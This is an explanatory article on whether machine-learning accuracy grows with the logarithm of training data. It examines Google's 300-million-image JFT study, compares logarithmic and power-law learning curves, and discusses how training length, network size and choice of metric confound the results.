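# Does accuracy grow with the logarithm of labelled data? The evidence from large-scale studies

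## What it means for accuracy to grow with the logarithm of the data

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples paired with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "horse" or a recording with its transcript. The answer is called the label, and a collection of these pairs is labelled data. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels more closely. Researchers then test the model on examples that weren't used in training. Accuracy is the percentage of these that the model gets right, and error is the remaining percentage.

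A learning curve shows how that score changes with the amount of training data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines it as the expected error on new examples as a function of n, the number of training examples. "Expected" means averaged over many possible training sets of size n, since the result from a single set can be well off the trend. Researchers estimate the curve by training copies of a model on random subsets of increasing size and scoring each copy on held-out test examples. Ideally, they also retune the training settings at each size, because settings that work well for a thousand examples may work badly for a million.

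Many engineers also use "learning curve" for a plot of performance against the number of passes through a fixed dataset. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a large database of learning curves, calls this an "epoch-wise" curve and uses "sample-wise" for a plot of performance against the number of training examples. Only the sample-wise curve is relevant to how much additional labels would help.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google (2017) reported in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, using a collection of 300 million images, that performance on vision tasks rises with the logarithm of the amount of training data. This means each tenfold increase in data brings the same gain, so going from ten thousand examples to a hundred thousand helps as much as going from ten million to a hundred million. How much this matters to anyone who pays for labels depends a good deal on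 what "training data" means.

### Three things that go by the name of labelled data

In its plainest sense, labelled data means examples of the task itself that people have annotated. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a dataset for finding and outlining objects in everyday scenes, took over 70,000 hours of paid work. A model trained on those outlines is then tested on outlining objects in new pictures. The number of such examples is what matters to someone deciding whether to hire more annotators.

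Other datasets contain weakly labelled examples, whose answers somebody already produced for another purpose. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued that speech recognition and machine translation had advanced furthest in language technology because people transcribe and translate every day for their own needs, which leaves large training sets "in the wild". Parsing a sentence into its grammatical parts is an easier problem, but nobody does it routinely. A parsing dataset therefore needs skilled annotators, who are slow and expensive and often disagree.

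The third quantity is the number of weakly labelled pretraining examples, whose effect researchers measure on a different task. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large general dataset; fine-tuning then adapts the model to a specific task with a smaller set of examples. The 2017 result concerns pretraining data. An algorithm had labelled the 300 million images from web signals, and about a fifth of its labels were wrong. The researchers varied the number of these images and measured, among other things, how well the fine-tuned model found objects in COCO. They kept COCO's human-made labels fixed. Gupta (2017) states in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, the blog post that announced the work, that the study did not look at task-specific data, such as whether more hand-drawn boxes would help.

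There is no fixed rate for converting one of these counts into another. A model might gain three points from ten times the pretraining images and eight from ten times the boxes, or the reverse. The benefit of adding one kind of data can also depend on how much there is of another. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model pretrained on growing amounts of unlabelled text and then fine-tuned for translation. Extra pretraining brought little or no improvement when the set of translated sentences was already large enough. A flat curve for one kind of data can therefore mean that there is already enough of the other.

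The 2009 essay also gave the 2017 paper its title, but it offered no formula for how accuracy grows with data. It compared the Brown Corpus, a million words of English with hand-corrected grammatical tags, with a trillion-word collection that Google released in 2006, and judged that the larger collection's size outweighed its fragments and spelling mistakes. The only pattern it described was a "threshold of sufficient data": a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions. This evidence could not show whether accuracy jumps at a threshold or rises steadily with each tenfold increase in data. The essay ended by recommending unlabelled data, because there is so much more of it.

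### The arithmetic of the logarithmic law

Written out, the logarithmic law is

accuracy = a + b log10(n)

where log10(n) counts the tenfold steps from 1 up to n: it is 3 for a thousand examples and 6 for a million. The number b is the gain, in percentage points, per tenfold increase. The number a is formally the accuracy at a single example, though in practice it only sets the height of the line. Researchers also call this pattern log-linear scaling.

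To gain one more point, n must grow by a factor of 10^(1/b), which is 1.58 when b is 5, 3.2 when b is 2, and 10 when b is 1. A gain of five points takes 10 times the data when b is 5, about 316 times when b is 2, and 100,000 times when b is 1. Doubling the dataset adds about 0.3 times b, or 1.5 points when b is 5 and 0.3 when b is 1.

Each further point of accuracy requires multiplying the data by the same factor, so the number of extra examples needed grows with the dataset. With b = 5 again, someone who holds a million labelled images needs about 585,000 more to gain a point, while someone who holds 100 million needs about 58 million more. The gain from one extra example falls in proportion to 1/n. Under this law, accuracy keeps rising as data is added, but each point needs more examples than the last, and the size of b determines which of these matters in practice.

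### The rival curves

Viering and Loog list fourteen formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves, including the logarithm. Of the other thirteen, three matter most here.

Under a power law, error = c n^(-β), where n is the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by 10^(-β). *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports curves measured at the Chinese company Baidu for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech. The exponent β usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35. At 0.35, a tenfold increase removes 55% of the remaining error, and halving the error takes about seven times the data, whereas at 0.07 a tenfold increase removes 15%, and halving the error takes about 20,000 times the data.

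A power law with an error floor adds a constant: error = c n^(-β) + e. Here e is the error that remains however much data is added, for instance because some test labels are wrong or two answers are equally defensible. The model can also cause a floor. When Hestness and colleagues trained translation models of fixed size, each curve flattened towards a constant, but when they chose the best model size for each amount of data, the power law held over a longer range. A plateau at one model size therefore doesn't prove that more data has stopped helping.

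The S-shaped curve includes the beginning as well as the end. One version in Viering and Loog's list, which they abbreviate MMF4, can be rearranged as

score = s + (t - s) / (1 + k n^(-d))

where s is the starting level, t is the final level, and k and d set where the rise happens and how steep it is. The start matters because a model with too little data can only guess. In the image experiments of Hestness and colleagues, models with fewer than about 25 pictures per category did roughly as well as chance. The team sketched the typical curve as a region of guessing, then a region of power-law improvement, then a region of irreducible error, although none of their real applications had yet reached the last.

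Similar S-curves appear when performance is plotted against quantities other than the number of labelled examples. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds them in benchmark accuracy plotted against training computation, and *EdgeBench* (2026) finds them in AI agents' scores plotted against the logarithm of hours worked. Although these curves may have the same form, they are not evidence of how accuracy grows with labelled data.

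The axes determine which curve looks straight. A semi-log plot puts n on a logarithmic axis and the score on a linear one, while a log-log plot puts both n and the error on logarithmic axes.

| Curve | Plain axes (accuracy) | Semi-log axes (accuracy) | Log-log axes (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic law | Steep, then ever slower, with no ceiling | Straight line upwards | Bends down ever more steeply |
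| Power law | Steep, then flattens towards 100% | Rises, with each gain smaller than the last | Straight line downwards |
| Power law with error floor | Steep, then flattens below 100% | Rises, then levels off below 100% | Straight at first, then levels off |
| S-shaped curve | Rises, then flattens; a slow start too if d is above 1 | Flat, then nearly straight, then flat | Flat, then falling, then flat if an error floor remains |

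The semi-log column can mislead, because the S-curve above departs from a straight line by less than one per cent of its total rise through the middle half of that rise. With d = 0.5, that stretch covers almost two tenfold increases in data, so researchers who sampled only within it would mistake the curve for a logarithmic law.

A logarithmic law for accuracy cannot hold indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If a classifier with a thousand categories reaches 70% on a million images and gains five points with each tenfold increase in data, the formula predicts 100% at a trillion images and 105% at ten trillion. Viering and Loog call the logarithmic formula suspect for this reason, which applies to any measure with an upper bound. The formula also fails for very small datasets, since it predicts 40% accuracy from a single image, where guessing would give 0.1%. The objection about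 the upper bound is sound, but it does not show at what size the formula stops working. If the same classifier gained two points per tenfold increase, the formula would reach 100% only at 10^21 images, far more than anyone will ever label, so it could in principle hold for any real dataset.

The choice of formula matters for extrapolation. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 60% when the data increases tenfold. After a second tenfold increase, a logarithmic law gives 70%, a plain power law 68%, and a power law with a 20% error floor about 67%. Measurement noise could easily hide gaps of that size. But after five tenfold increases in total, the three formulas give 100%, 84% and 76%.

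### How the measure changes the shape

The discussion so far has used accuracy as the score, but many of the experiments use other measures. On tests with many categories, accuracy can be either top-1, which counts only the model's first choice, or top-5, which accepts the right answer anywhere among the model's five best guesses.

Finding objects in a picture needs a more elaborate score, because the model has to name each object and draw a box around it. A box counts as correct if it has the right category and overlaps the true box by enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover. The scorer ranks all the boxes for one category by the model's confidence and works down the list, noting at each point the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under the plot of precision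 against recall is the average precision for that category. The mean over all categories is the mean average precision, or mAP, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. A point of mAP does not correspond to any fixed number of correct pictures. Sun and colleagues report two versions. mAP@.5 requires an overlap of at least 50%, and the stricter mAP@[.5,.95] averages the results over thresholds from 50% to 95%.

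Speech researchers use word error rate, which is the smallest number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the correct transcript into the system's output, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. An example in the textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* has six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against a 13-word transcript, for a rate of 76.9%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%.

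The choice of error measure alters the learning curve even when nothing else changes. For the same image models, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of 0.309 for top-1 error and 0.488 for top-5 error, so ten times as much data cuts top-1 error by about half and top-5 error by about two thirds. *Metric-Dependent Scaling Laws for Sketched Multiclass Softmax Regression* (2026) reports the same effect under fully controlled conditions, with a simulated student model learning from a simulated teacher. In one experiment, the excess classification error falls with a slope of 0.43 on log-log axes, while the disagreement measure falls with a slope of 0.21.

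The choice of measure can even turn a logarithmic law into a curve that accelerates. Suppose a problem has ten steps that must all be right, and each tenfold increase in data raises the success rate per step by five percentage points, from 80% to 85%, 90% and 95%. If the steps are independent, the share of fully correct solutions rises from 11% to 20%, 35% and 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the sudden jumps in ability that some researchers see in language models to such measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also cites a reply by Du and colleagues, who report that some tipping points remain with continuous measures, so the choice of measure may not explain every jump.

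In the translation experiments of Isik and colleagues, two scores changed differently as the amount of pretraining text grew. Cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the correct next word, followed a power law with a floor. BLEU, which rates a translation by its overlap with a human one, followed a logarithm raised to a fitted power, which is a straight line on semi-log axes only when that power is 1. When the pretraining text matched the languages of the task poorly and the fine-tuning set was small, BLEU sometimes fluctuated or fell as the pretraining text grew, even though cross-entropy kept improving.

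## The 300-million-image experiment behind the claim

Between 2012 and 2017, the networks that researchers trained to recognise images grew from 7 layers to more than 100, and the processors that ran them became much faster. But the usual training set was still ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs that people had checked and sorted into 1,000 categories. Gupta recalls that this led people at Google to ask whether ten times the data would double the accuracy, and whether the gains would stop at some point. The team could test this because Google already had a collection about 250 times larger than ImageNet.

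### The JFT-300M collection

That collection, JFT-300M, is internal to Google and derives from the data behind its image search. It contains 300 million web images with 375 million labels from 18,291 categories, including 1,165 types of animal and 5,720 types of vehicle. An algorithm assigned the labels using web signals, links between pages and user feedback. It started with more than a billion image-label pairs and kept those most likely to be correct. About 20% of the remaining labels are wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses are labelled "tortoise". The number of missing labels is unknown because nobody has listed everything in the images.

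The categories vary widely in size. The dataset has more than two million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors, and over 3,000 categories have fewer than 100 images each. Sun and colleagues used a hand-made hierarchy to fill in some missing labels, so that a picture labelled "apple" also counted as "fruit".

### How the team varied the data

The researchers used ResNet-101, a standard image network with 101 layers. They drew random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images, trained a new copy of the network on each, and compared these copies with one trained on the full set. They trained each copy for four passes over its images.

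Random subsets have an advantage over separately collected datasets, because the mix of subjects and the share of wrong labels stay the same at every size. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Google researchers replaced JFT-300M with a successor of nearly 3 billion images. The model trained on the successor was already better before it had seen as many images as JFT-300M contains. Neither model had repeated any images by then, so the two datasets must have differed in something besides size.

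The team then moved each pretrained network to tasks with human-made labels. These included object detection on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 categories and 16,551 training images. They also included segmentation, which means assigning every pixel of a picture to a category. The segmentation score, mean intersection over union, applies the overlap measure for detection boxes to whole regions and averages it over categories.

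For detection, the researchers fine-tuned the whole network in one method. In the other, they froze every layer before the last block, so that only the final part could learn from the new labels. Freezing tests pretraining more directly, because training on the hand-drawn boxes can't make up for weaknesses in the earlier layers.

Training on the full set took 50 graphics processors about two months. The complete schedule would have run for 90 million steps, or about ten passes through the images, but the team ran short of time and stopped at 36 million.

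### What the larger dataset gained

The table compares pretraining on ImageNet with pretraining on all of JFT-300M, and with JFT training that started from an ImageNet model.

| Task | Score | ImageNet | JFT-300M | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO detection | mAP@[.5,.95] | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 detection | mAP@.5 | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 segmentation | Mean intersection over union | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
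| COCO human pose | Average precision | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

The larger set raised scores on every task but came nowhere near doubling any of them. On ImageNet itself, a network pretrained on JFT-300M and then fine-tuned reached a top-1 accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 77.5% for one trained on ImageNet alone.

The logarithmic claim is based on results from the subsets. Detection and segmentation scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data, most clearly when the early layers were frozen. In the slides *Learning from Web-scale Image Data For Visual Recognition*, Sun calls the growth "log-linear" and reports no saturation at 300 million images, whereas in an earlier study detection had levelled off at 100 million Flickr images.

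Sun and colleagues plot these scores without printing the numbers, but they report two of the COCO values in other experiments. Pre-training on a 30-million-image subset gave 31.9 mAP, and pre-training on the full set gave 36.8 on the same validation images, a gain of 4.9 points for ten times as many images.

The 30-million-image subset came from a test of whether the number of categories mattered. A second subset of the same size, restricted to 941 categories that match ImageNet's, scored 31.2. The team concluded that the benefit came from having more images and that finer labels added little. A gap of 0.7 points between two training runs is weak evidence that finer labels helped at all, at least for detecting COCO's 80 everyday object categories.

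Network size mattered more. Pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised the COCO score by 1.87 points with a 50-layer network and by 3 points with a 152-layer network. The subset experiment used just the 101-layer network, so its slope applies only to that network. A smaller network would probably have given a flatter line.

The researchers also checked whether the networks had seen the test pictures before. JFT-300M contained near-duplicates of 1,648 of the 8,000 COCO validation images and 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000. Removing the duplicated images changed the COCO score only from 36.8 to 36.7 and ImageNet accuracy from 79.2% to 79.3%, so memorised test images are not a serious objection to the result.

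### A straight line through four points

Sun and colleagues judged the shape of the curve by eye, from four dataset sizes covering about a thirtyfold range. They did not fit a power law or a curve with a ceiling for comparison. Hestness and colleagues, who were fitting power laws at Baidu in the same year, questioned the logarithmic conclusion.

A short calculation shows how little we can conclude from four points. The next table shows three curves that pass through the two known COCO scores, treating 100 minus mAP as the error. The ceiling of 50 points in the last row is only an illustration.

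| Curve | 10M | 30M | 100M | 300M | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic law | 29.6 | 31.9 | 34.5 | 36.8 | 41.7 |
| Power law, no floor | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.5 | 36.8 | 41.3 |
| Power law, ceiling of 50 | 29.0 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 36.8 | 40.4 |

Within the range tested, the curves never differ by more than 0.6 points. Detection scores can vary by nearly that much for incidental reasons. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) reports scores of 42.3, 42.3, 41.9 and 42.2 for the same pretrained detector fine-tuned on COCO for four different lengths of time. The 2017 scores therefore fit a logarithm, but they fit the rival curves about equally well, including one that eventually levels off.

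The team also measured ImageNet accuracy only for the full set, so the curves relating performance to the amount of data show mAP and intersection over union instead. Later citations tend to omit these qualifications. For example, *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a review, lists "logarithmic improvement" as a finding of this study and of a later one on Instagram images.

### More images also meant more training

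A larger problem with the design is that every subset got four passes, so a network with ten times the images also trained for ten times as many steps. At 32 images per step, four passes take 1.25 million steps on 10 million images and 12.5 million on 100 million. The plot would have the same shape with training steps on the horizontal axis, so it can't show whether the extra images or the extra steps raised the score.

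Another result in the paper gives a rough idea of how much of the gain came from longer training rather than more images. On the full set, the COCO score was 35.0 after 12 million steps (1.3 passes), 36.1 after 24 million and 36.8 after 36 million. Training used no new images after the first pass, yet the score kept rising, roughly with the logarithm of training length. It rose by 3.7 points per tenfold increase in steps over the first interval and 4.0 over the second, compared with 4.9 when images and steps grew together. Longer training alone could therefore explain about three quarters of the slope. This estimate depends on a handful of runs and assumes that extra passes raise the score as much on a small dataset as on a large one, which is doubtful.

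The ImageNet results show how much stopping training early can lower the scores of networks trained on a small dataset. Networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images scored 22.2 on COCO after 3 passes, 25.9 after 6, 27.4 after 12 and 34.5 after 150. Networks pretrained on the 30-million-image JFT subset, which is 25 times as large, scored only 31.9 after 4 passes. The logarithmic line through the JFT scores reaches 34.5 only at about 100 million images.

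Training length can't be the whole explanation here, because the two networks processed similar numbers of images, about 160 million for ImageNet, counting repeats, and 120 million for the JFT subset. ImageNet also had cleaner labels, and its network used different training settings.

One of those settings was the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the network. Training normally starts with a high rate and ends with a low one, and in the detector runs of He and colleagues, accuracy rises sharply each time the rate drops. For JFT-300M, the team cut the rate by 10% every 3 million steps and used the same schedule for the subsets. The 10-million-image network therefore finished close to its starting rate, while the full run finished at about 30% of it. The higher final rate probably lowered the small subsets' scores and made the line steeper.

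To separate the two factors, researchers have to vary them independently. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) trained networks at Google with every combination of five dataset sizes, from 1.28 to 13 million images, and five training lengths. They fine-tuned each network on ImageNet and tested it on harder collections of photographs and video frames. At a fixed training length, more data always helped. Longer training also helped, up to a point that depended on the dataset. With subsets of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, the longest schedule did worse than a medium one unless the network had all 13 million images. With JFT subsets, the longest schedule often did better even on about a million images, so a network could still improve between roughly 360 and 900 passes. By comparison, four passes over 10 million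 images is very little training.

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, suggest why the effects of data and training length are so hard to separate. They trained classifiers for 100 passes over 50,000 synthetic images, and identical copies for a single pass over 5 million. The two groups had similar test errors until the first had almost memorised its training set and stopped improving. Enlarging the small dataset mainly delayed this. On this account, more data helps largely because models can usefully train for longer, so an experiment that stops every run after four passes misses most of the effect. In the 300-million-image experiment, the network trained on 10 million images had almost certainly not memorised them when its training ended.

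Nobody has reported the most direct test, which would be to train on the 30-million-image subset for 40 passes and compare the result with four passes over the full set. Work on language models gives some idea of what to expect. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that a model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), Chai and Xiong found that a second pass is worth 87 to 102% as much as new text. The average value of repeated text falls to half that of new text after four to ten passes, depending on how much training the model gets for its size. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the point at which repetition starts to hurt also depends on the batch size, the number of examples in each training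 step.

If images behave like text, 40 passes over the smaller subset would recover part of the gap but not all of it, but they may not. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026), which concerns training without labels, using fewer distinct images for the same total training helped, hurt or made no difference, depending on the dataset.

### Free labels and borrowed scores

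The team varied only the automatically labelled images, so even a perfectly controlled version of the experiment would not show how much human annotation improves accuracy. Sun says it is an open question whether the gains from task-specific data would plateau.

Kaiming He and colleagues supply some evidence on this, although their main aim was to find out whether detectors need pretraining. They varied the number of annotated COCO images used to train detectors that had been pretrained on ImageNet. The scores were 9.9 mAP with 1,000 images, 16.0 with 3,500, 26.0 with 10,000, 36.3 with 35,000 and 41.1 with the full 118,000. The nearly twelvefold increase from 10,000 to 118,000 images added 15 points, about three times what a tenfold increase in JFT images added in the 2017 study. The ratio is approximate because the two teams used different detectors and He's team changed its training settings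 for the smaller sets. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that, at these sizes, a tenfold increase in hand-drawn boxes raised accuracy much more than a tenfold increase in automatic labels. The COCO scores don't follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis either. The gain per tenfold increase was largest in the middle of the range and had fallen by more than half at the top.

Their main result raises another doubt about using transfer scores to measure the value of data. A detector that started from random weights and trained only on COCO scored 36.8 after a standard schedule, against 40.3 for one pretrained on ImageNet. With three times as much training on COCO, the scores were 41.3 and 41.1 respectively, so pretraining had sped up learning without raising the final score. Pretraining did raise the final score when annotated images were scarce. On PASCAL VOC, with about 15,000 training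 images, the pretrained detector reached 82.7 mAP and the other never exceeded 77.6.

Something similar may have happened with JFT-300M. At the same 50% overlap threshold, pretraining on it raised the score by 3.3 points on COCO and 5.1 on PASCAL VOC, which has far fewer annotations. He and colleagues did not test JFT pretraining, so they have not shown that its advantage on COCO would disappear with longer fine-tuning. They do show that the size of such an advantage depends on how many human labels the second task has and how long the network trains on them, so the slope of the 2017 line depends partly on the use of COCO.

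### The authors' own reading

Sun and colleagues acknowledged that they had taken their training schedules and settings from experience with a million images, and that searching for better ones would have required too much computation. They therefore think their results understate the impact of data at every dataset size they tested.

Later work supports them on one point, that their networks could have done better. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) made 40 passes over JFT-300M, ten times as many as in the earlier experiment. They found that progress can look flat over eight weeks of processor time and become obvious only over eight months. They also found that more data can seem harmful when training is too short. A network given the usual ImageNet amount of training on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k did worse than one trained on ImageNet itself, but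 it did better with three to ten times as much training.

The true slope isn't necessarily steeper. Better training would leave it unchanged if all the scores rose equally, and would make it shallower if the small subsets' scores rose most. The ImageNet scores, which climbed 12 points between 3 and 150 passes, make the second case more likely. The COCO results of Kolesnikov and colleagues do too. They made at least 40 passes over every dataset and got 41.7 from 1.3 million images, 43.2 from 14 million and 43.8 from 300 million. Between 14 million and 300 million images, the gain was about half a point per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9 points within the 2017 subsets, although Kolesnikov and colleagues' datasets differ in their labels as well as their size.

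Sun and colleagues made restrained claims about the curve. They wrote that "modest performance improvements are still possible for exponential increases of the data", and complained that the field put enormous effort into models and almost none into datasets. They hoped others would build larger datasets, and also saw promise in learning without labels. Gupta wanted researchers to find out whether the gains would continue beyond a billion images.

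## Larger image collections, where the line held and where it bent

Two years before the Google study, a team at Facebook trained networks on up to 100 million photographs and found that accuracy stopped improving at about 50 million. In 2018 another Facebook team trained on up to 3.5 billion images, and accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of images. Google researchers later found both patterns within one set of experiments. The gain from more images depended on the network's size, how long it trained and the test used.

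### An early plateau on Flickr

*Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data* (Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2015) used 99.2 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The labels were the words in each photograph's title, caption and hashtags, which nobody had checked. The team discarded the 500 most common words, such as "the" and "of", and trained networks to predict which of the next 1,000 went with each picture. Each network was scored on the share of its ten most confident words that the photographer had used. Photographs had 3.7 of the 1,000 words on average, so perfect predictions would have scored only about 37%.

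AlexNet, a seven-layer network, reached 18%. Its score kept rising well beyond a million images but levelled off after about 50 million. The team then froze the networks and used their outputs to recognise scenes, actions, flowers and other subjects. Good results on these tasks also took tens of millions of images.

Sun and colleagues later cited this work as a case of object detection levelling off. That isn't quite right, because the PASCAL VOC test in the Flickr study required models only to identify the kinds of object in a picture, not to draw boxes around them. Sun and colleagues suggested that accuracy levelled off partly because Flickr photographs are less varied and have noisier labels than images from the whole web, but mainly because the networks were too small to benefit from so much data.

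Joulin and colleagues had also suspected that the networks were limiting their results. On ImageNet, the newer GoogLeNet made less than half as many top-5 errors as AlexNet (10.7% against 24.0%), yet it predicted Flickr words only slightly better. GoogLeNet was deeper but had fewer parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. When the team pretrained on Flickr instead of ImageNet, AlexNet's PASCAL VOC score rose from 59.8 to 62.4, while GoogLeNet's fell from 77.1 to 73.2. This fits the idea that GoogLeNet had too few parameters to learn well from the Flickr data, but the team did not train a much larger network to check.

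### From 3.5 million to 3.5 billion Instagram images

Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) provided much of the missing evidence in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*. They trained networks to predict the hashtags on public Instagram images, using datasets of 3.5 million to 3.5 billion images. They kept only hashtags that matched nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and merged synonyms, so that "#brownbear" and "#ursusarctos" counted as one label. One set of about 1,500 hashtags matched ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and a broader set had about 17,000.

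The three networks all had 101 layers but differed in width, with 43, 88 and 193 million parameters. After pretraining, the team froze each network and trained only a linear classifier, a single layer that takes a weighted sum of the network's outputs. The tests were versions of ImageNet with 1,000, 5,000 and 9,000 categories and a collection of 200 bird species. As in 2017, freezing the networks prevented the test task's own labels from hiding the effect of pretraining. The larger versions of ImageNet have millions of these labels.

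Accuracy rose by a nearly constant amount each time the number of Instagram images grew by a given factor. Larger networks gained more from each increase on every test. The best scores on the 1,000-category test were 83.3% with 940 million images and the matched hashtags, and 83.6% with 3.5 billion images and the broader set of hashtags.

This is better evidence for a logarithmic law than the 2017 experiment because it covers a thousandfold range instead of a thirtyfold one and measures accuracy directly. To check how much the results varied by chance, the team pretrained two networks on different random samples of a billion images, and their results differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Training length still grew with the data, but much more slowly, whereas in the 2017 study the two grew in step. Training went from 120 passes over 1.2 million images to two passes over 3.5 billion,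 so the number of images processed rose about 49-fold while the data grew about 2,900-fold.

On the 1,000-category test and the bird test, accuracy fell below the logarithmic trend as it approached its upper limit, where gains necessarily shrink. On the tests with 5,000 and 9,000 categories, accuracy also fell below the trend between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images, although it did not seem to be near a limit there.

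Mahajan and colleagues concluded that their networks were too small for billions of images. In a separate test, they kept the data at 940 million images and widened the network from 193 million parameters to 466 million and then 829 million. Fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.1% and then 85.4%, while networks trained on ImageNet alone stayed at about 79.6% at every width. The team did not pretrain the widest networks on 3.5 billion images, so the bend could have another cause, such as too little training with two passes over the largest dataset.

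The Instagram experiments also make label noise a less convincing explanation for the Flickr plateau. When the team replaced 10% of the hashtags with random ones, ImageNet accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two points. Random errors are easier to average out than consistent ones, so the test probably understates the harm from real noise. Words from Flickr captions also describe a picture more loosely than a chosen set of hashtags does. But the losses were small enough that noise alone is unlikely to explain the plateau.

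The choice of hashtags mattered about as much as the number of images. On the 1,000-category test, networks trained on the matched hashtags beat networks trained on twice as many images with less suitable ones. On the 9,000-category test, networks trained on the broad set of hashtags scored about seven points higher. For birds, the matched set was better up to about 100 million images, and the broad set beyond that. We therefore can't use a learning curve measured with one set of labels to predict how fast accuracy would rise with another.

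Results on COCO were mixed. More pretraining data consistently improved object detection in the larger networks, but it helped the smallest network little or not at all and sometimes made it worse. The best detector scored 45.2, compared with 43.7 after pretraining on ImageNet. The gain was larger when boxes needed only a 50% overlap to count as correct, which suggests that pretraining on hashtags helps networks name objects more than locate them. The score for locating human joints fell from 67.0 to 65.3, whereas pretraining on JFT-300M had improved performance on this task in 2017.

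### What network size and training length do to the curve

Google researchers raised accuracy on ImageNet by more than nine points while pretraining on the same image collection, JFT-300M, by using bigger networks, a new design and better training. Sun and colleagues had reached 79.2%. The Big Transfer network of Kolesnikov and colleagues reached 87.5%, and the first large Vision Transformer reached 88.6%. A Vision Transformer cuts a picture into small squares and processes them together, much as a language model processes words.

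In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, the Google team varied data, network size and training length separately, using up to 3 billion images with machine-assigned labels. In one test, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on only ten labelled images from each ImageNet category. The table gives the best accuracy on this test, in per cent, across all training lengths.

| Network size | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
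|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million parameters | 51.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| 22 million | 66.5 | 67.5 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| 86 million | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| 303 million | 72.2 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 |

A hundredfold increase in data raised accuracy by half a percentage point for the smallest network and by 9.3 points for the network with 303 million parameters.

Even this larger network did not follow a logarithmic law. It gained 7.3 points between 30 million and 300 million images but only 2.0 between 300 million and 3 billion. It scored 81.5% at 3 billion images, below the 86.8% predicted by a logarithmic line through its first two scores and the 84.9% predicted by a plain power law.

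A power law with an error floor fits better than a straight line. With the floor at about 17.7% error, the curve passes through the scores at 30 million, 300 million and 3 billion images, and it predicts 80.9% accuracy at 1 billion, where the team measured 81.0%. This is a weak test, because a formula with three adjustable constants can nearly always pass through three points, so only the fourth point checks the fit. But the curve does suggest why a straight line fails here.

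That floor would come from the network and its training, not from the task. A network with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on the same 3 billion images, scored 84.9%, well above the 82.3% at which the fitted curve levels off. The smaller network also gained another point on the same images when the team doubled its training from 8 billion to 16 billion images, counting repeats.

The next table follows the 303-million-parameter network through training. Each row compares networks that had processed the same total number of images.

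| Images processed, counting repeats | 30 million different images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 million | 49.6 | 49.7 | 50.6 | 49.7 |
| 490 million | 69.3 | 71.4 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| 1.6 billion | 72.2 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| 16 billion | 67.2 | 78.7 | 81.0 | 81.5 |

Early in training, the size of the dataset made almost no difference. Once the network had seen 1.6 billion images, counting repeats, 30 million different images were too few, but 3 billion were no better than 300 million. The two largest collections gave better results only with much longer training. By then, the network trained on 30 million images had seen each one more than 500 times, and its accuracy had fallen five points from its peak, probably because it was memorising them.

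The row for 1.6 billion images comes close to the comparison that the 2017 study lacked, because both networks had the same amount of training. One had made about 55 passes over 30 million images and the other about 5.5 passes over 300 million. Having ten times as many different images added 4.8 points. With roughly four passes over each dataset, as in 2017, the smaller one gave 57.4% and the larger one would have given about 76%, judging from the scores for less and more training. The apparent gain would have been about 18 points, nearly four times as large. The network and the test both differ from those of 2017, so this ratio doesn't apply to the COCO results, but it shows how much a fixed number of passes can exaggerate the value of more data.

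The formula that the Google team fitted is also easy to misread as a learning curve. It is

error = a (C + d)^(-b) + c

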